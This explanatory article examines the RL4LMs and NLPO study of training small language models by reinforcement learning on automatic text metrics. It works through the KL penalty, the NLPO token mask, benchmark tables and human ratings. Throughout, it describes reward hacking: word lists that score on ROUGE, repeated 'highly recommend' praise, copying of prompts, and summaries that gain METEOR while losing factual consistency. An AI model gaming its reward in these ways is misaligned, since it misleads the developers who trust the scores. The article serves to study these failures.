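# Reward hacking when language models are trained on automatic text metrics: the RL4LMs and NLPO study

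## How a language model is trained on an automatic score, and two ways to restrain it

An automatic metric is a program that scores generated text, for example by counting the words it shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same purpose. Researchers in translation and summarization use such metrics to compare systems because they cost almost nothing to run. A metric can also be used to train a language model. The model writes a text, the metric scores it, and a learning algorithm uses the score as a reward, adjusting the model so that high-scoring text becomes more likely. The danger is reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without getting better at what the score is meant to measure.

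In October 2022, Ramamurthy, Ammanabrolu and six colleagues from the Allen Institute for AI, Fraunhofer IAIS and elsewhere published *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing?*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICLR the following year. They asked whether reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward instead of copying worked answers, is a practical way to train models that write. Critics had found it much less stable for language than ordinary supervised training, and the field had no common software or benchmark to settle the question. The group supplied a software library (RL4LMs), a benchmark of text-generation tasks (GRUE) and a new algorithm (NLPO). They used GPT-2 with 117 million parameters and T5-base with 220 million. These models were small even then, as OpenAI had already trained a 175-billion-parameter model by reinforcement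 learning.

### Many choices, one score

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens and T5's has about 32,000. At each step, the model gives every token a probability of coming next, and the program draws one. Ramamurthy and colleagues treat this as a decision process. The state is the prompt plus everything written so far. An action is the choice of one token, and its only effect is to add that token to the end of the text. The episode stops when the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit. The policy is the language model itself, which turns a state into probabilities for the next token.

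Supervised training gives the model a target at every position, namely the next token in the human-written example. A metric instead returns one number for the whole text. In the custom reward template on the public code page of AllenAI's *RL4LMs* library, the function returns 0 at every step until the text is complete, and then returns a score. A word count also cannot be differentiated with respect to the model's parameters, so the usual method of following the gradient of the error does not work. In the study's film-review task, the model continues a review by 48 tokens. With 50,000 options at each position, there are more than 10²²⁵ possible continuations, and the metric rates one complete continuation at a time.

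The algorithm must therefore estimate how much each of the 48 choices contributed to the final score. A second network, the value network, helps by predicting from any partial text how much reward is still to come. Tokens that lead to more reward than predicted get a positive advantage, and training makes them more probable, while tokens that lead to less get a negative advantage and become less probable.

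A discount factor, γ, also affects how much of the final score reaches an early token, because it shrinks the reward for every step between that token and the end. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe 0.95 as their standard setting, though their list of film-review settings has 0.99. At 0.95 the first of 48 tokens receives about 9% of the final reward, and at 0.99 about 62%. With γ = 1 there is no discount, and the whole text in effect counts as a single action. This arrangement was more common in work of the time.

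Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017, is the algorithm that turns advantages into changes of the model. It works in rounds. The current policy writes a batch of texts, the metric scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy on that batch before throwing it away and collecting a new one. The adjustment has a brake. For each token PPO computes the ratio ρ between its probability now and its probability when the policy wrote the text. As *Lecture 4* of the RLHF Book, an online textbook on training from human feedback, sets it out, the quantity that PPO maximizes for a token with advantage A is

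min( ρ·A , clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A ).

Clipping replaces any value outside the range with the nearest end of the range. Ramamurthy and colleagues set ε to 0.2. Suppose a token had probability 0.10 when the policy generated it, and it turned out well. Raising that probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further in that round brings no additional improvement.

The clip limits how much the policy can change in each round but not over the whole of training, because each new round measures its ratio from the current policy. The film-review runs had 50 rounds (64,000 steps in rounds of 1,280). A probability that grows by a fifth in each round is about 9,000 times larger by the end, so a token could go from one chance in ten thousand to near certainty while staying within the clip. PPO alone will therefore move a policy far from ordinary language if doing so keeps raising the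 score.

### Why the score keeps rising in the wrong direction

RL4LMs builds on the packages HuggingFace, for the language models, and stable-baselines3, for the reinforcement learning. A user chooses the reward in a configuration file, where two entries, "rouge" and "rouge1", are enough to train a summarizer on ROUGE-1. AllenAI counts more than 20 metrics in the library that can serve as the reward. Some count overlapping words or word sequences (ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR). Others use a neural network to compare meanings (BERTScore, BLEURT), are suited to one particular task, or use a classifier's score, such as how positive a film review sounds.

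ROUGE-1 is about the simplest of these, and a constructed example is enough to break it. Let the reference be "a man in an apron cuts sausage in the kitchen", which has ten words. Now score this output:

"sausage cut hat kitchen apron"

Three of its five words occur in the reference (sausage, kitchen, apron), so precision is 3/5. Those three cover three of the reference's ten words, so recall is 3/10. The usual summary of the two is F1, their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.6 × 0.3 / (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.4. Compare a fluent sentence that describes the same scene in other words: "someone is preparing food wearing protective clothing". It shares no word with the reference and scores 0. (Versions of ROUGE that reduce words to their stems would match "cut" to "cuts" and give the word list 0.53.)

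PPO gives the word list a positive advantage and the sentence a negative one. The calculation does not account for the fact that only the sentence is English. ROUGE-2, a stricter overlap metric that counts pairs of neighbouring words, gives the list a score of 0 but still rewards other fragments. For example, "in the kitchen an apron" scores 0.46 because three of its four word pairs appear in the reference, even though it has no verb and mentions neither the man nor the sausage.

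In some tasks, a policy can exploit overlap without seeing the reference because the prompt reveals most of what the reference contains. CommonGen, one of the GRUE tasks, presents a handful of concepts and asks for a sensible sentence that uses them all, so the human-written references contain those concepts. In early runs, Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the policy learned to repeat the concepts from the prompt, producing output much like the word list above. They added a penalty of 1 when word sequences from the prompt appeared in the output, but only for models with no prior supervised training on the task.

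Learned metrics also have weaknesses. A sentiment classifier, for example, gives high scores to positive language whether or not it fits the review. When PPO's clip was the only restraint, the film-review models produced stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" regardless of what came before. A grammar check would not have caught this, because the praise is good English.

The two restraints that the study examines are more general than patching each metric as tricks appear, and neither requires knowing the trick in advance.

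### The KL penalty

Before training starts, one keeps a frozen copy of the model. This is the reference model (no relation to the reference text). During training the algorithm deducts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy's token probabilities move away from those of the frozen copy. The measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. Ramamurthy and colleagues took the scheme from earlier work on human preferences, and in particular from Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. In its standard form the reward for choosing token a after text s is

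R̂ = R − β · [ log π(a|s) − log π₀(a|s) ]

where R is the task reward, π the policy, π₀ the reference model and β a coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. For a single token the bracket can be positive or negative. Averaged over the tokens that the policy itself would choose, it equals the KL divergence, which is never below zero.

Suppose the reference model gives a token probability 0.10 and the policy has raised it to 0.40. The bracketed term is then log 4, about 1.39. With β at 0.1, the starting value in the film-review runs, the penalty for choosing that token is about 0.14. The sentiment rating lies between 0 and 1, so eight such tokens in one continuation carry a total penalty larger than the highest possible rating. The penalty applies at every token, while the task reward comes once at the end. The policy can still drift from the reference model if doing so raises the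 task reward by more than the penalty.

The paper prints the two terms in the bracket in reverse order, as log π₀ − log π. With the minus sign in front of β, that formula would reward the policy for moving away from the reference model, so the order is almost certainly a mistake. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) gives the usual ratio, with the trained policy on top. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reverses the ratio but adds the term instead of subtracting it, and adding β times log(π₀/π) on average equals subtracting β times the divergence.

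Choosing β is awkward, because the right strength depends on the task and on how large its rewards happen to be. Ziegler and colleagues either fixed β or let it vary to hold the divergence near a chosen target, and Ramamurthy and colleagues took the second course. Their rule is

e = clip( (KL − target) / target , −0.2 , 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + K · e), with K generally set to 0.2.

Suppose the target is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 0.15. The relative error is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, which is clipped to 0.2. Then β rises by 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, from 0.100 to 0.104. If the divergence had been below target, β would have fallen, allowing the policy to diverge more.

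The controller in the released RL4LMs code uses 0.1 where the paper uses 0.2, so the same measurement would raise β by only 2%. *Lecture 10* of the RLHF Book also gives 0.1 for the original rule. β changes slowly with either value. Because of the clip, it rises no faster when the policy is at ten times the target than at 1.2 times, and doubling it takes 18 increases in a row under the paper's rule and about 35 under the code's. β therefore depends heavily on its starting value and the target.

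Those settings differed between tasks. The film-review runs tried targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1. For CommonGen without supervised training, the target was 2.0 and β started at 0.001, a hundredth of the film-review value, so the penalty on the token in the example above would have been about 0.001 instead of 0.14. The models that gamed CommonGen despite a KL penalty therefore began training with a light one.

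A KL penalty is also only as good as the model it points back to. If the reference model cannot do the task at all, staying close to it means staying close to bad output, and Ramamurthy and colleagues put the copying of prompts on CommonGen partly down to this. Their remedy was a supervised warm start: train the model on human-written examples first, then freeze that version as the reference model. The penalty then pulls towards sentences of roughly the right kind. (More recent practice has moved away from the adaptive rule, towards a small fixed β or, in much training for reasoning, no KL term at all, according to the same lecture.)

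### The NLPO mask

Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO) keeps PPO and the KL penalty and also restricts which tokens the policy may try. Most reinforcement learning algorithms for discrete choices were developed on problems with far fewer options than the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary, and the researchers suspected that the vocabulary's size was a main cause of unstable training. Nearly all of those tokens make no sense at any given point in a text. Earlier researchers had ruled out useless actions in problems with many possible actions, such as text-based games, and NLPO does this using the model's own probabilities.

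It proceeds as follows.

1. Make a copy of the current policy, and replace it with a fresh copy every μ updates. In between, the copy does not change.
2. At each position in a text, rank the tokens by the probability that the copy gives them, and take the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to more than p. This is the top-p set.
3. Set the probability of every other token to zero and rescale the rest so that they again add up to 1. Draw the next token from what remains.
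4. Score the finished texts, deduct the KL penalty and update the policy with PPO.

In this example, p is 0.9, as in the main experiments, and the vocabulary has five tokens. The policy has changed somewhat since the last copy was made.

| Token | Probability in the copy | Probability in the current policy | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
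| C | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0 |
| E | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 |

In the copy, A and B together reach 0.80, which is not enough. Adding C brings the total to 0.95, so the mask keeps these three tokens. Their probabilities under the current policy total 0.80, and dividing each by 0.80 gives the last column. Token D's probability has almost quadrupled since the copy, presumably because of what the policy learned from other texts, and now equals C's. The mask still excludes D because it uses the old probability of 0.04. At the next copy, A, B and C will total only 0.80, so the mask will also keep D.

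Of the two new settings, p controls how tight the mask is, and μ sets how many updates pass before the copy that produces the mask is refreshed. At p = 1 the mask bars nothing, so NLPO is the same as PPO. The listed value of μ is 5 for film reviews and 20 for CommonGen. If one update means one round of 1,280 steps, the copy was refreshed about ten times during a full run on either task, not counting the shorter runs after a warm start.

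The film-review settings restrict every method, including PPO, to the 50 most probable tokens when it generates text. NLPO adds a second filter that lags behind the policy and adapts to the context. Its top-p set may contain a single token where the next word is obvious and dozens where it is not.

The paper is inconsistent about which network generates the training texts. In the main text, the current policy generates them and the copy supplies only the mask, but in the pseudocode (Algorithm 1) the masked copy generates them. The difference is modest in the example, where the copy would draw A, B and C with probabilities 0.53, 0.32 and 0.16 instead of 0.50, 0.31 and 0.19. In principle it matters more, because PPO assumes that its texts come from the policy it is about to update, or one very close to it, and a copy that is 20 updates old may not be close enough. The group more likely ran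 the main text's version. That version matches the project's own web page, AllenAI's *Natural Language Policy Optimization*, in which the copy masks and the learner samples from what is left. It also fits the RL4LMs documentation, in which the training buffer stores a mask alongside each observation and the stored steps are described as coming from the current policy. The documentation is weaker evidence than it sounds, though, because the library adapted that code from stable-baselines3.

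### A fixed anchor and a moving one

Ramamurthy and colleagues present the mask as a complement to the KL penalty. The reference model dates from before reinforcement learning, so it reflects nothing the policy has learned since. The copy is recent, so the probabilities it assigns to next tokens already reflect the task. This is a reasonable argument that the mask makes training more efficient, since the policy tries fewer implausible tokens. It is a weaker argument that the mask limits reward hacking, and the paper describes the design as a balance between task-relevant information and the risk of reward hacking.

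When a sentiment classifier supplies the reward, training can make a phrase like "highly recommend" much more likely. Suppose the reference model gives "highly" a probability of 0.02 at some point in a review, and training has raised it to 0.60. The KL penalty compares the two probabilities and, at β = 0.1, subtracts 0.34 from the reward each time the policy uses the word there. Because the reference model never changes, the comparison is with 0.02 for the rest of the run. The mask might have barred the word at the start. But if the word's probability rises anyway, through reviews in which it was allowed, the next copy of the policy used to set the mask will have the higher probability, and the mask will allow the word.

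Once the copy gives "highly" a probability above 0.9, the mask even blocks every other word, because "highly" is then the only word in the top-p set. The mask can block a gaming phrase while it is rare, but after the phrase becomes probable, only the KL penalty discourages it.

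## What the automatic scores showed

GRUE collects seven writing tasks from existing datasets. Each task has one or more metrics for how well a text accomplishes the task and one for how naturally it reads.

| Dataset | What the model writes | Task metrics | Naturalness metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | A positive continuation of a film review | Sentiment classifier | Perplexity under GPT-2 |
| CommonGen | A sensible sentence using given concepts | CIDEr, ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR, coverage | SPICE |
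| CNN/Daily Mail | A summary of a news article | ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU, SummaC (factual consistency) | BERTScore |
| ToTTo | A sentence describing highlighted cells of a Wikipedia table | SacreBLEU, PARENT | BLEURT |
| WMT-16 | A German translation of an English text | BLEU, ROUGE, METEOR, chrF, TER | BERTScore |
| NarrativeQA | An answer to a question about a story | ROUGE, METEOR, BLEU | BERTScore |
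| DailyDialog | The next line of a conversation | METEOR, intent classifier | BERTScore |

Ramamurthy and colleagues trained a model for each task in five ways: supervised training alone, PPO alone, NLPO alone, supervised training followed by PPO, and supervised training followed by NLPO. The baseline was the model without this additional training, prompted to do the task (zero-shot). They used GPT-2 to continue film reviews and, according to the main text, T5-base for the other tasks, although the dialogue appendix lists GPT-2 for dialogue too. The Allen Institute for AI reports more than 2,000 experiments on the library's code page.

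Most runs trained on one metric, and the researchers then scored the result on all of them. For CommonGen, they trained separate models on ROUGE-1, an average of three ROUGE scores, METEOR, SPICE, CIDEr, and an equal mix of SPICE and CIDEr. Comparing the scores can expose gaming, because a policy that has learned to write better sentences should raise most of them, while one that exploits a quirk of METEOR will raise METEOR and leave the others flat or lower. The comparison is less informative when the metrics are similar, since a list of the right words can raise ROUGE, BLEU and METEOR at once. Averaging the scores also hides the differences between them, and the paper's summary charts show averages, so most of the evidence is in the appendix tables.

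### Film reviews

In the film-review task, the model receives up to 64 tokens of a real review and must write 48 more that are as positive as possible, even if the review is hostile. A classifier trained on the dataset's sentiment labels provides both the reward and the test score. A perplexity of 32 means that the text was about as hard for GPT-2 to predict as if each token were drawn at random from 32 equally likely options. The table gives means over five training runs with different random seeds. Its last column counts the word pairs that occur only once in all the generated text, so a low number means repetitive output.

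| Training | Sentiment | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| Supervised | 0.539 | 35.5 | 51,151 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 | 46,294 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 | 31,714 |

Removing the KL penalty raised sentiment scores far above those of the other methods. Perplexity rose by about eight points, and the number of word pairs that appeared only once fell by a third from the zero-shot level, which fits the stock praise these models produced. In the last row, NLPO's mask was active throughout the run, but the results are almost the same as PPO's in every column, so the mask alone did not stop the hacking.

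The KL penalty keeps the policy close to GPT-2, and perplexity is low when GPT-2 assigns a text high probability, so the penalty lowers perplexity almost automatically. The supervised model, trained on positive reviews that people wrote, had a higher perplexity than either algorithm with the penalty. A difference of a point or two in perplexity therefore does not show that one text is better written than another. The word-pair count, which does not depend on GPT-2, also indicates that something went badly wrong without the penalty.

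Ramamurthy and colleagues also varied how much divergence the penalty allows. With targets of 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, PPO reached sentiment scores of 0.546, 0.594 and 0.602, while perplexity rose only from 33.1 to 33.8. Their next setting removed the penalty entirely, so the results don't show how much further a looser penalty could have raised sentiment before the text got worse.

The KL penalty was still needed when training started from the supervised model. Without it, sentiment reached 0.796 with PPO and 0.777 with NLPO, at perplexities of 42.9 and 41.0. With it, sentiment was 0.626 and 0.620, and perplexity was about 35 for both.

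With the penalty on, the mask makes little difference in these runs. NLPO's lead of 0.009 in sentiment is smaller than the standard deviation of either method across seeds (0.023 for NLPO and 0.012 for PPO). At a target of 0.05, PPO had the higher sentiment, 0.594 to 0.582. At 0.02, NLPO had higher sentiment but also higher perplexity. The researchers nevertheless conclude from these figures that NLPO does better on both measures.

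### Was NLPO tuned harder than PPO?

NLPO does better in other tables in the same appendix, with sentiment of 0.637 and perplexity of 32.7, against 0.605 and 33.5 for PPO. The gap is wider than the standard deviations. Different settings explain part of the discrepancy between the tables. The listed film-review configuration refreshes the mask every 5 updates and uses a discount factor of 0.99, while the better figures come from a refresh every 20 updates and a discount factor of 0.95. NLPO's sentiment score changes more between the two sets of results than PPO's, which is 0.602 in one and 0.605 in the other.

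The group took the other settings from its best PPO model and then tried eight combinations of NLPO's own two, p and μ, so NLPO benefited from PPO's tuning plus eight further attempts. The 0.637 is the highest of the eight scores, and it was measured on the same validation reviews used to select it. This favours NLPO, though it probably does not account for the whole gap.

In the full sweep of NLPO settings, five of the eight combinations of p and μ scored below PPO's 0.605 on sentiment, and three scored above it. With μ at 20, sentiment was 0.579 for p = 0.1, 0.588 for both 0.3 and 0.5, 0.619 for 0.7 and 0.637 for 0.9. With p at 0.9, it was 0.594 when the mask was refreshed at every update, 0.622 at every 10 and 0.603 at every 50. All eight combinations had lower perplexity than PPO, by between 0.1 and 1.1 points. A mask with well-chosen settings may bring a small gain in sentiment, but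 a user who guessed at p and μ would have been about as likely to lower it as to raise it.

One experiment gives better support for the mask. The researchers trained the reward classifier on only a tenth of the labels, used it for reinforcement learning, and scored the results with a classifier trained on all of them. PPO and NLPO reached almost the same sentiment score, 0.598 and 0.599, but NLPO's perplexity was lower, at 33.5 against 35.9. With half the labels, the perplexity gap was about as wide. A weak classifier is the sort of reward that a policy might exploit, so this hints that the mask helps when the reward is poor. But the KL penalty was evidently active in these runs too, since sentiment stayed near 0.6, and the comparison again uses the settings that suited NLPO best.

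The discount factor mattered more than the mask. At γ = 1, where the whole continuation counts as one action, perplexity rose to 41.0 for PPO and 43.7 for NLPO, as high as in the runs without a KL penalty. Ramamurthy and colleagues describe the PPO result as reward hacking and instability, and the NLPO result as a loss of performance. Instability seems the better word for both, because the text became less natural without earning much extra reward. PPO's sentiment score rose only from 0.605 to 0.651, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the number of word pairs that appeared only once did not fall sharply, as it had in the runs without the penalty. At γ = 0.5 the policies learned almost nothing, with sentiment scores of 0.511 and 0.490.

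### CommonGen and the warm start

On CommonGen, early policies copied the prompt, so the researchers deducted a point for overlap with it. They report that reward hacking persisted despite this penalty, and that switching to metrics designed for the task did not stop it. SPICE extracts the objects, attributes and relations in a sentence and compares them with those in the references. CIDEr counts the word sequences shared with the references and gives more weight to unusual ones. Coverage is the percentage of the given concepts that appear in the output.

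| Training | Reward | SPICE | CIDEr | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | none | 0.115 | 6.20 | 91.1 |
| PPO | SPICE | 0.175 | 6.57 | 69.3 |
| NLPO | SPICE | 0.168 | 4.69 | 57.0 |
| PPO | CIDEr | 0.143 | 6.88 | 80.1 |
| NLPO | CIDEr | 0.103 | 3.96 | 49.6 |
| Supervised | none | 0.299 | 16.39 | 94.5 |
| Supervised + PPO | CIDEr | 0.283 | 15.50 | 96.3 |
| Supervised + NLPO | CIDEr | 0.285 | 15.74 | 96.4 |
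| Supervised + PPO | METEOR | 0.295 | 16.80 | 97.7 |
| Supervised + NLPO | METEOR | 0.292 | 16.57 | 97.4 |

When NLPO was trained on SPICE, SPICE rose by almost half, but CIDEr fell by a quarter, METEOR and ROUGE-L also fell, and the share of concepts used dropped from 91% to 57%. The GRUE benchmark was built to detect this pattern. SPICE is also GRUE's naturalness metric for this task, so in these runs the policy was trained on the score meant to check it.

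Some of the fall in coverage may be a side effect of the one-point penalty for repeating the prompt. The untrained model scored 91% largely by repeating the list of concepts it was given, and the penalty gives a policy an incentive to use fewer of those words. The fall in CIDEr is harder to explain this way.

When CIDEr was the reward, NLPO's CIDEr score fell from 6.20 to 3.96. This is failed optimization rather than reward hacking, because the policy did not even gain the score it was trained on. One possible cause is that the models produced text differently in training and testing. In training they drew tokens at random from the most probable ones, but for the test the researchers used beam search, which looks for a highly probable whole sentence. In their implementation advice, the researchers warn that such a mismatch can produce high rewards in training and low scores in testing, an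 effect they saw especially in translation.

Without a warm start, NLPO was also worse than PPO, with lower SPICE and CIDEr scores for five of the six rewards, all except METEOR. This is expected from the researchers' account of the mask, in which a mask built from the policy's probabilities removes the wrong tokens if the policy has learned nothing about the task.

The role of the KL penalty has much the same explanation. T5-base, the reference model, tends to repeat the list when asked for a sentence with "apron", "kitchen" and "sausage". If it gives "man" a probability of 0.001 as the second word, and the policy has learned to give it 0.5, the penalty for choosing "man" is β times log 500, or about 6.2β. A proper sentence contains several such words. Repeating the list incurs little or no penalty, because the reference model would have done the same. The penalty therefore pushes the policy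 back towards nonsense.

It is less clear whether this penalty was large enough to matter. β began at 0.001, so the penalty for the word "man" would at first have been 0.006. If the divergence had stayed well above target through all 200 rounds of training, β could have risen to about 2.5 under the paper's rule, or to about 0.05 under the slower rule in the released code. The researchers do not report how β changed, and the CommonGen test scores include no run without the penalty. Another, simpler explanation for the failure is that a model rarely earns the reward for a sensible sentence if it almost never writes one, so it has little to learn from.

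The supervised warm start solved the problem, but it changed both the starting policy and the reference model, so its success fits either explanation. Separating the two effects would require starting from the supervised model while keeping the original T5 as the reference. The Allen Institute for AI says on its project page, *GRUE (General Reinforced-Language Understanding Evaluation)*, that the warm start is important because of its role in the KL constraint. That is plausible, but the experiment does not establish it.

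Nearly all of the improvement came from the supervised stage. It raised CIDEr to 16.39, and after reinforcement learning CIDEr was between 15.5 and 16.8, depending on the reward. Using CIDEr as the reward lowered CIDEr with either algorithm. All twelve combinations of algorithm and reward ended with a lower SPICE than the supervised model, including those trained on SPICE. Reinforcement learning did raise coverage, from 94.5% to between 96% and 98%.

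### News summaries

Ramamurthy and colleagues' own scores give some reason to doubt their claim that summarization is among the tasks that are not easily hacked. Training with PPO on METEOR raised the METEOR score from 0.256 to 0.301 but lowered SummaC, which estimates whether the article supports each statement in the summary, from 0.654 to 0.527. METEOR cannot distinguish a true sentence from a false one made of the same words, so a policy can gain reward even when its summaries misstate the article. With the same reward, NLPO raised METEOR slightly less, to 0.292, and lowered SummaC less, to 0.578.

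The loss was not a necessary price for a higher METEOR. The supervised model reached 0.309 with SummaC unchanged at 0.654. Nor was it confined to one reward: all six combinations of algorithm and metric without a warm start ended below the untrained model on factual consistency, though ROUGE-1 cost much less than METEOR did. After a warm start the direction reversed, and SummaC rose to between 0.722 and 0.743. The researchers' remark that models trained by reinforcement learning are factually consistent holds for the second group only. (These are single figures without standard deviations, so the smaller differences may be noise.)

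A crude baseline shows how easy it is to score well on METEOR. Copying the first three sentences of the article scores 0.333, higher than every trained model in the comparison. The best of them, NLPO after a warm start, scored 0.319, and PPO scored 0.316.

NLPO again had more chances than PPO, because for each reward the group picked its best NLPO model from six settings and its best PPO model from two. The extra settings also show that NLPO's results can be sensitive to how often the mask is refreshed. With ROUGE-average as the reward and no warm start, refreshing the mask every 10 or 30 updates gave ROUGE-1 scores of 0.400 and 0.393 on the validation articles, but refreshing it every 20 gave 0.349, which is below the untrained model's test score of 0.372. This dip fits poorly with the claim that NLPO is the more stable algorithm.

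### The remaining tasks and the overall count

The results on ToTTo were similar to those on CommonGen. The untrained model scored 0.116 on PARENT, a metric that checks a sentence against both the table and the reference. The best run without a warm start reached 0.365, and supervised training reached 0.583. In the main text, the researchers call ToTTo prone to reward hacking and say the policy learned to repeat parts of the input, but in their summary table they mark it as not easily hackable, without defining "easily".

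On ToTTo, NLPO with a warm start reached a PARENT score of 0.596, which the group reports as better than any model on the public leaderboard, including some with 3 billion parameters. PPO with a warm start reached 0.595, so the high score is due much more to combining supervised and reinforcement learning than to NLPO's mask. There were still slight trade-offs between metrics after the warm start. Training with PPO on SacreBLEU raised that score from 0.457 to 0.474 but lowered PARENT from 0.583 to 0.573.

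Translation left little room for improvement, since T5 had already learned to translate from English to German in its original training. On WMT-16, T5 without further training had a SacreBLEU of 0.348, and the best trained models reached 0.355. IWSLT-2017, a second translation dataset, had one large drop, where PPO trained on BERTScore lowered BERTScore from 0.870 to 0.839 and cut the average output from 18.7 tokens to 11.6. NLPO with the same reward scored 0.866. On WMT-16, PPO scored higher than NLPO, at 0.882 compared with 0.876.

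For question answering, reinforcement learning alone barely helped. A ROUGE score that compares the answer with the closest reference rose from 0.117 to at most 0.124, while the supervised model scored 0.581. In dialogue, the reward combined METEOR with a classifier that checks whether the reply has the same intent as the reference, such as asking a question or giving information. The researchers report that reinforcement learning generally beat supervised training there on intent and the other automatic scores.

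The RL4LMs study reports that reinforcement learning alone beat supervised training on the automatic scores in two of the seven tasks, film reviews and dialogue. Its abstract, however, calls reinforcement learning generally better than supervised methods, and a passage in the main text adds summarization to the successes. For both film reviews and dialogue, a trained classifier supplied at least part of the reward and was also one of the test metrics. Supervised training never used that classifier, so one would expect a policy trained with reinforcement learning to score higher on it even if the policy had improved at nothing else.

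Reinforcement learning after a warm start does better, beating supervised training alone on six of the seven tasks, all except dialogue. The same table lists NLPO as beating PPO after a warm start on all seven tasks, but the detailed scores are much closer. PPO has the higher sentiment score on film reviews, each algorithm has the higher CIDEr score for three of the six CommonGen rewards, and their best SacreBLEU scores on WMT-16 are equal.

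## What human readers found

A list of the right words can score well on several metrics at once, but a person can see that it is not a sentence. Human raters also took no part in the training, so the policy could not learn what pleases them. Ramamurthy and colleagues collected ratings to check whether their metrics rank the models as people do. They also used the ratings to compare NLPO with PPO, and training with the KL penalty to training without it.

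### The rating study

The human ratings cover five of the seven tasks, leaving out translation and question answering. Three workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, rated each text on two five-point scales. One scale measured coherence, and the other measured sentiment for film reviews, common sense for CommonGen, correctness for ToTTo, and quality for summaries and dialogue. The researchers drew 100 texts per model for film reviews, CommonGen and dialogue (300 ratings on each scale), and 50 per model for summaries and ToTTo (150 ratings).

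The 56 workers had passed a trial round on film reviews, in which they had to stay within one point of a member of the research team and rarely differ much from each other. They still agreed only weakly in the main study. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement among raters with the disagreement expected by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

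Krippendorff's alpha measures how much the readers agreed with one another, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Alpha ranged from about 0.12 to 0.31 on film reviews. On CommonGen sentences from the model trained with NLPO after a warm start, it was 0.036 for coherence and 0.002 for common sense.

Those figures look worse than they are, because the paper gives a separate alpha for each model. If nearly all of a model's texts are about equally good, the raters have few real differences to agree on. The average of 300 ratings is also much steadier than any single rating, though small gaps between averages may still be noise. In the film-review results, a coherence gap of 0.30 has a p-value of 0.035, so a gap this large would be unlikely if the two models were equally good. A gap of 0.14 has a p-value of 0.776, so it is no evidence of a difference.

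### Film reviews

| Source of the continuation | Coherence | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | 4.13 | 3.01 |
| Zero-shot | 3.60 | 3.10 |
| Supervised | 3.51 | 3.43 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 3.46 | 3.58 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 3.49 | 3.61 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.36 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 3.16 | 4.41 |

Removing the KL penalty made the reviews much more positive and less coherent with either algorithm. Coherence fell by 0.30 with PPO and 0.33 with NLPO, and both drops are statistically significant. The human ratings are better evidence than the rise in perplexity because they do not depend on GPT-2, while perplexity and the KL penalty both do.

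The sample texts show what the raters were reacting to. Given a sober review of Ingmar Bergman's war film *Shame* as a prompt, PPO without the penalty continued with "I highly recommend these movies! I highly recommend these movies!" and marks of four and five out of five. The penalty did not entirely prevent such repetitive praise. NLPO with both the penalty and the mask continued a review of an Al Pacino performance with "A must see. Highly recommend. Highly recommend!"

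With the penalty on, the human ratings of PPO and NLPO differ by 0.03 on each scale (p = 0.9 for both), so they give no evidence that the mask made a difference.

PPO and NLPO both produced reviews that were more positive than the untrained model's, by about half a point, with no significant loss of coherence. Their leads over supervised training on sentiment were smaller and not statistically significant, at 0.15 for PPO (p = 0.591) and 0.18 for NLPO (p = 0.404). Ramamurthy and colleagues nevertheless list reinforcement learning as beating supervised training in human judgment on this task, in a summary table that they say is based on statistical analysis.

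### Where the mask made the text worse

On CommonGen and ToTTo, the untrained T5 could hardly do the task, and the raters saw large differences between methods.

| Training | CommonGen: coherence | CommonGen: common sense | ToTTo: coherence | ToTTo: correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 2.15 | 2.29 | 1.63 | 1.93 |
| PPO | 2.84 | 3.03 | 2.75 | 3.23 |
| NLPO | 2.00 | 2.13 | 2.25 | 2.61 |
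| Supervised | 4.39 | 4.21 | 4.59 | 4.54 |
| Supervised + PPO | 4.14 | 4.03 | 4.57 | 4.48 |
| Supervised + NLPO | 4.25 | 4.16 | 4.58 | 4.57 |

Without a warm start, NLPO's CommonGen sentences were no better than those of the untrained model, and PPO's were more than 0.8 points better than NLPO's on both scales. Given the concepts apron, cut, hat, kitchen and sausage, PPO wrote "sausage in the kitchen on an apron." NLPO wrote "sausage cut hat cut hat cut hat cut apron cut hat". PPO's version has no verb, but it is at least an English phrase. (The contrast is not always so stark. For another prompt NLPO produced "backhanded competition player reaches shuttlecock", which is arguably closer to a sentence than PPO's attempt.)

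This is the strongest evidence in the paper against a general claim that the mask reduces reward hacking. Some of NLPO's bad output may be failed learning instead, since hacking requires the reward to go up. On CommonGen, some rewards went up and others went down, and the rating tables do not name the reward behind each model. Even so, the mask was supposed to keep the policy away from implausible tokens, and the masked policy wrote less plausible text than the unmasked one.

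The ToTTo ratings also contradict the automatic scores. NLPO scored higher than PPO for three of the five rewards on PARENT, the metric that checks a sentence against the table, and the paper describes NLPO as the better of the two there. Raters scored NLPO about half a point lower than PPO on coherence and 0.6 lower on correctness, both with p = 0.001. In one sample that was meant to describe a concert date, the NLPO model repeated "Under My Spell Tour dates" four times and ended with a fragment of table markup.

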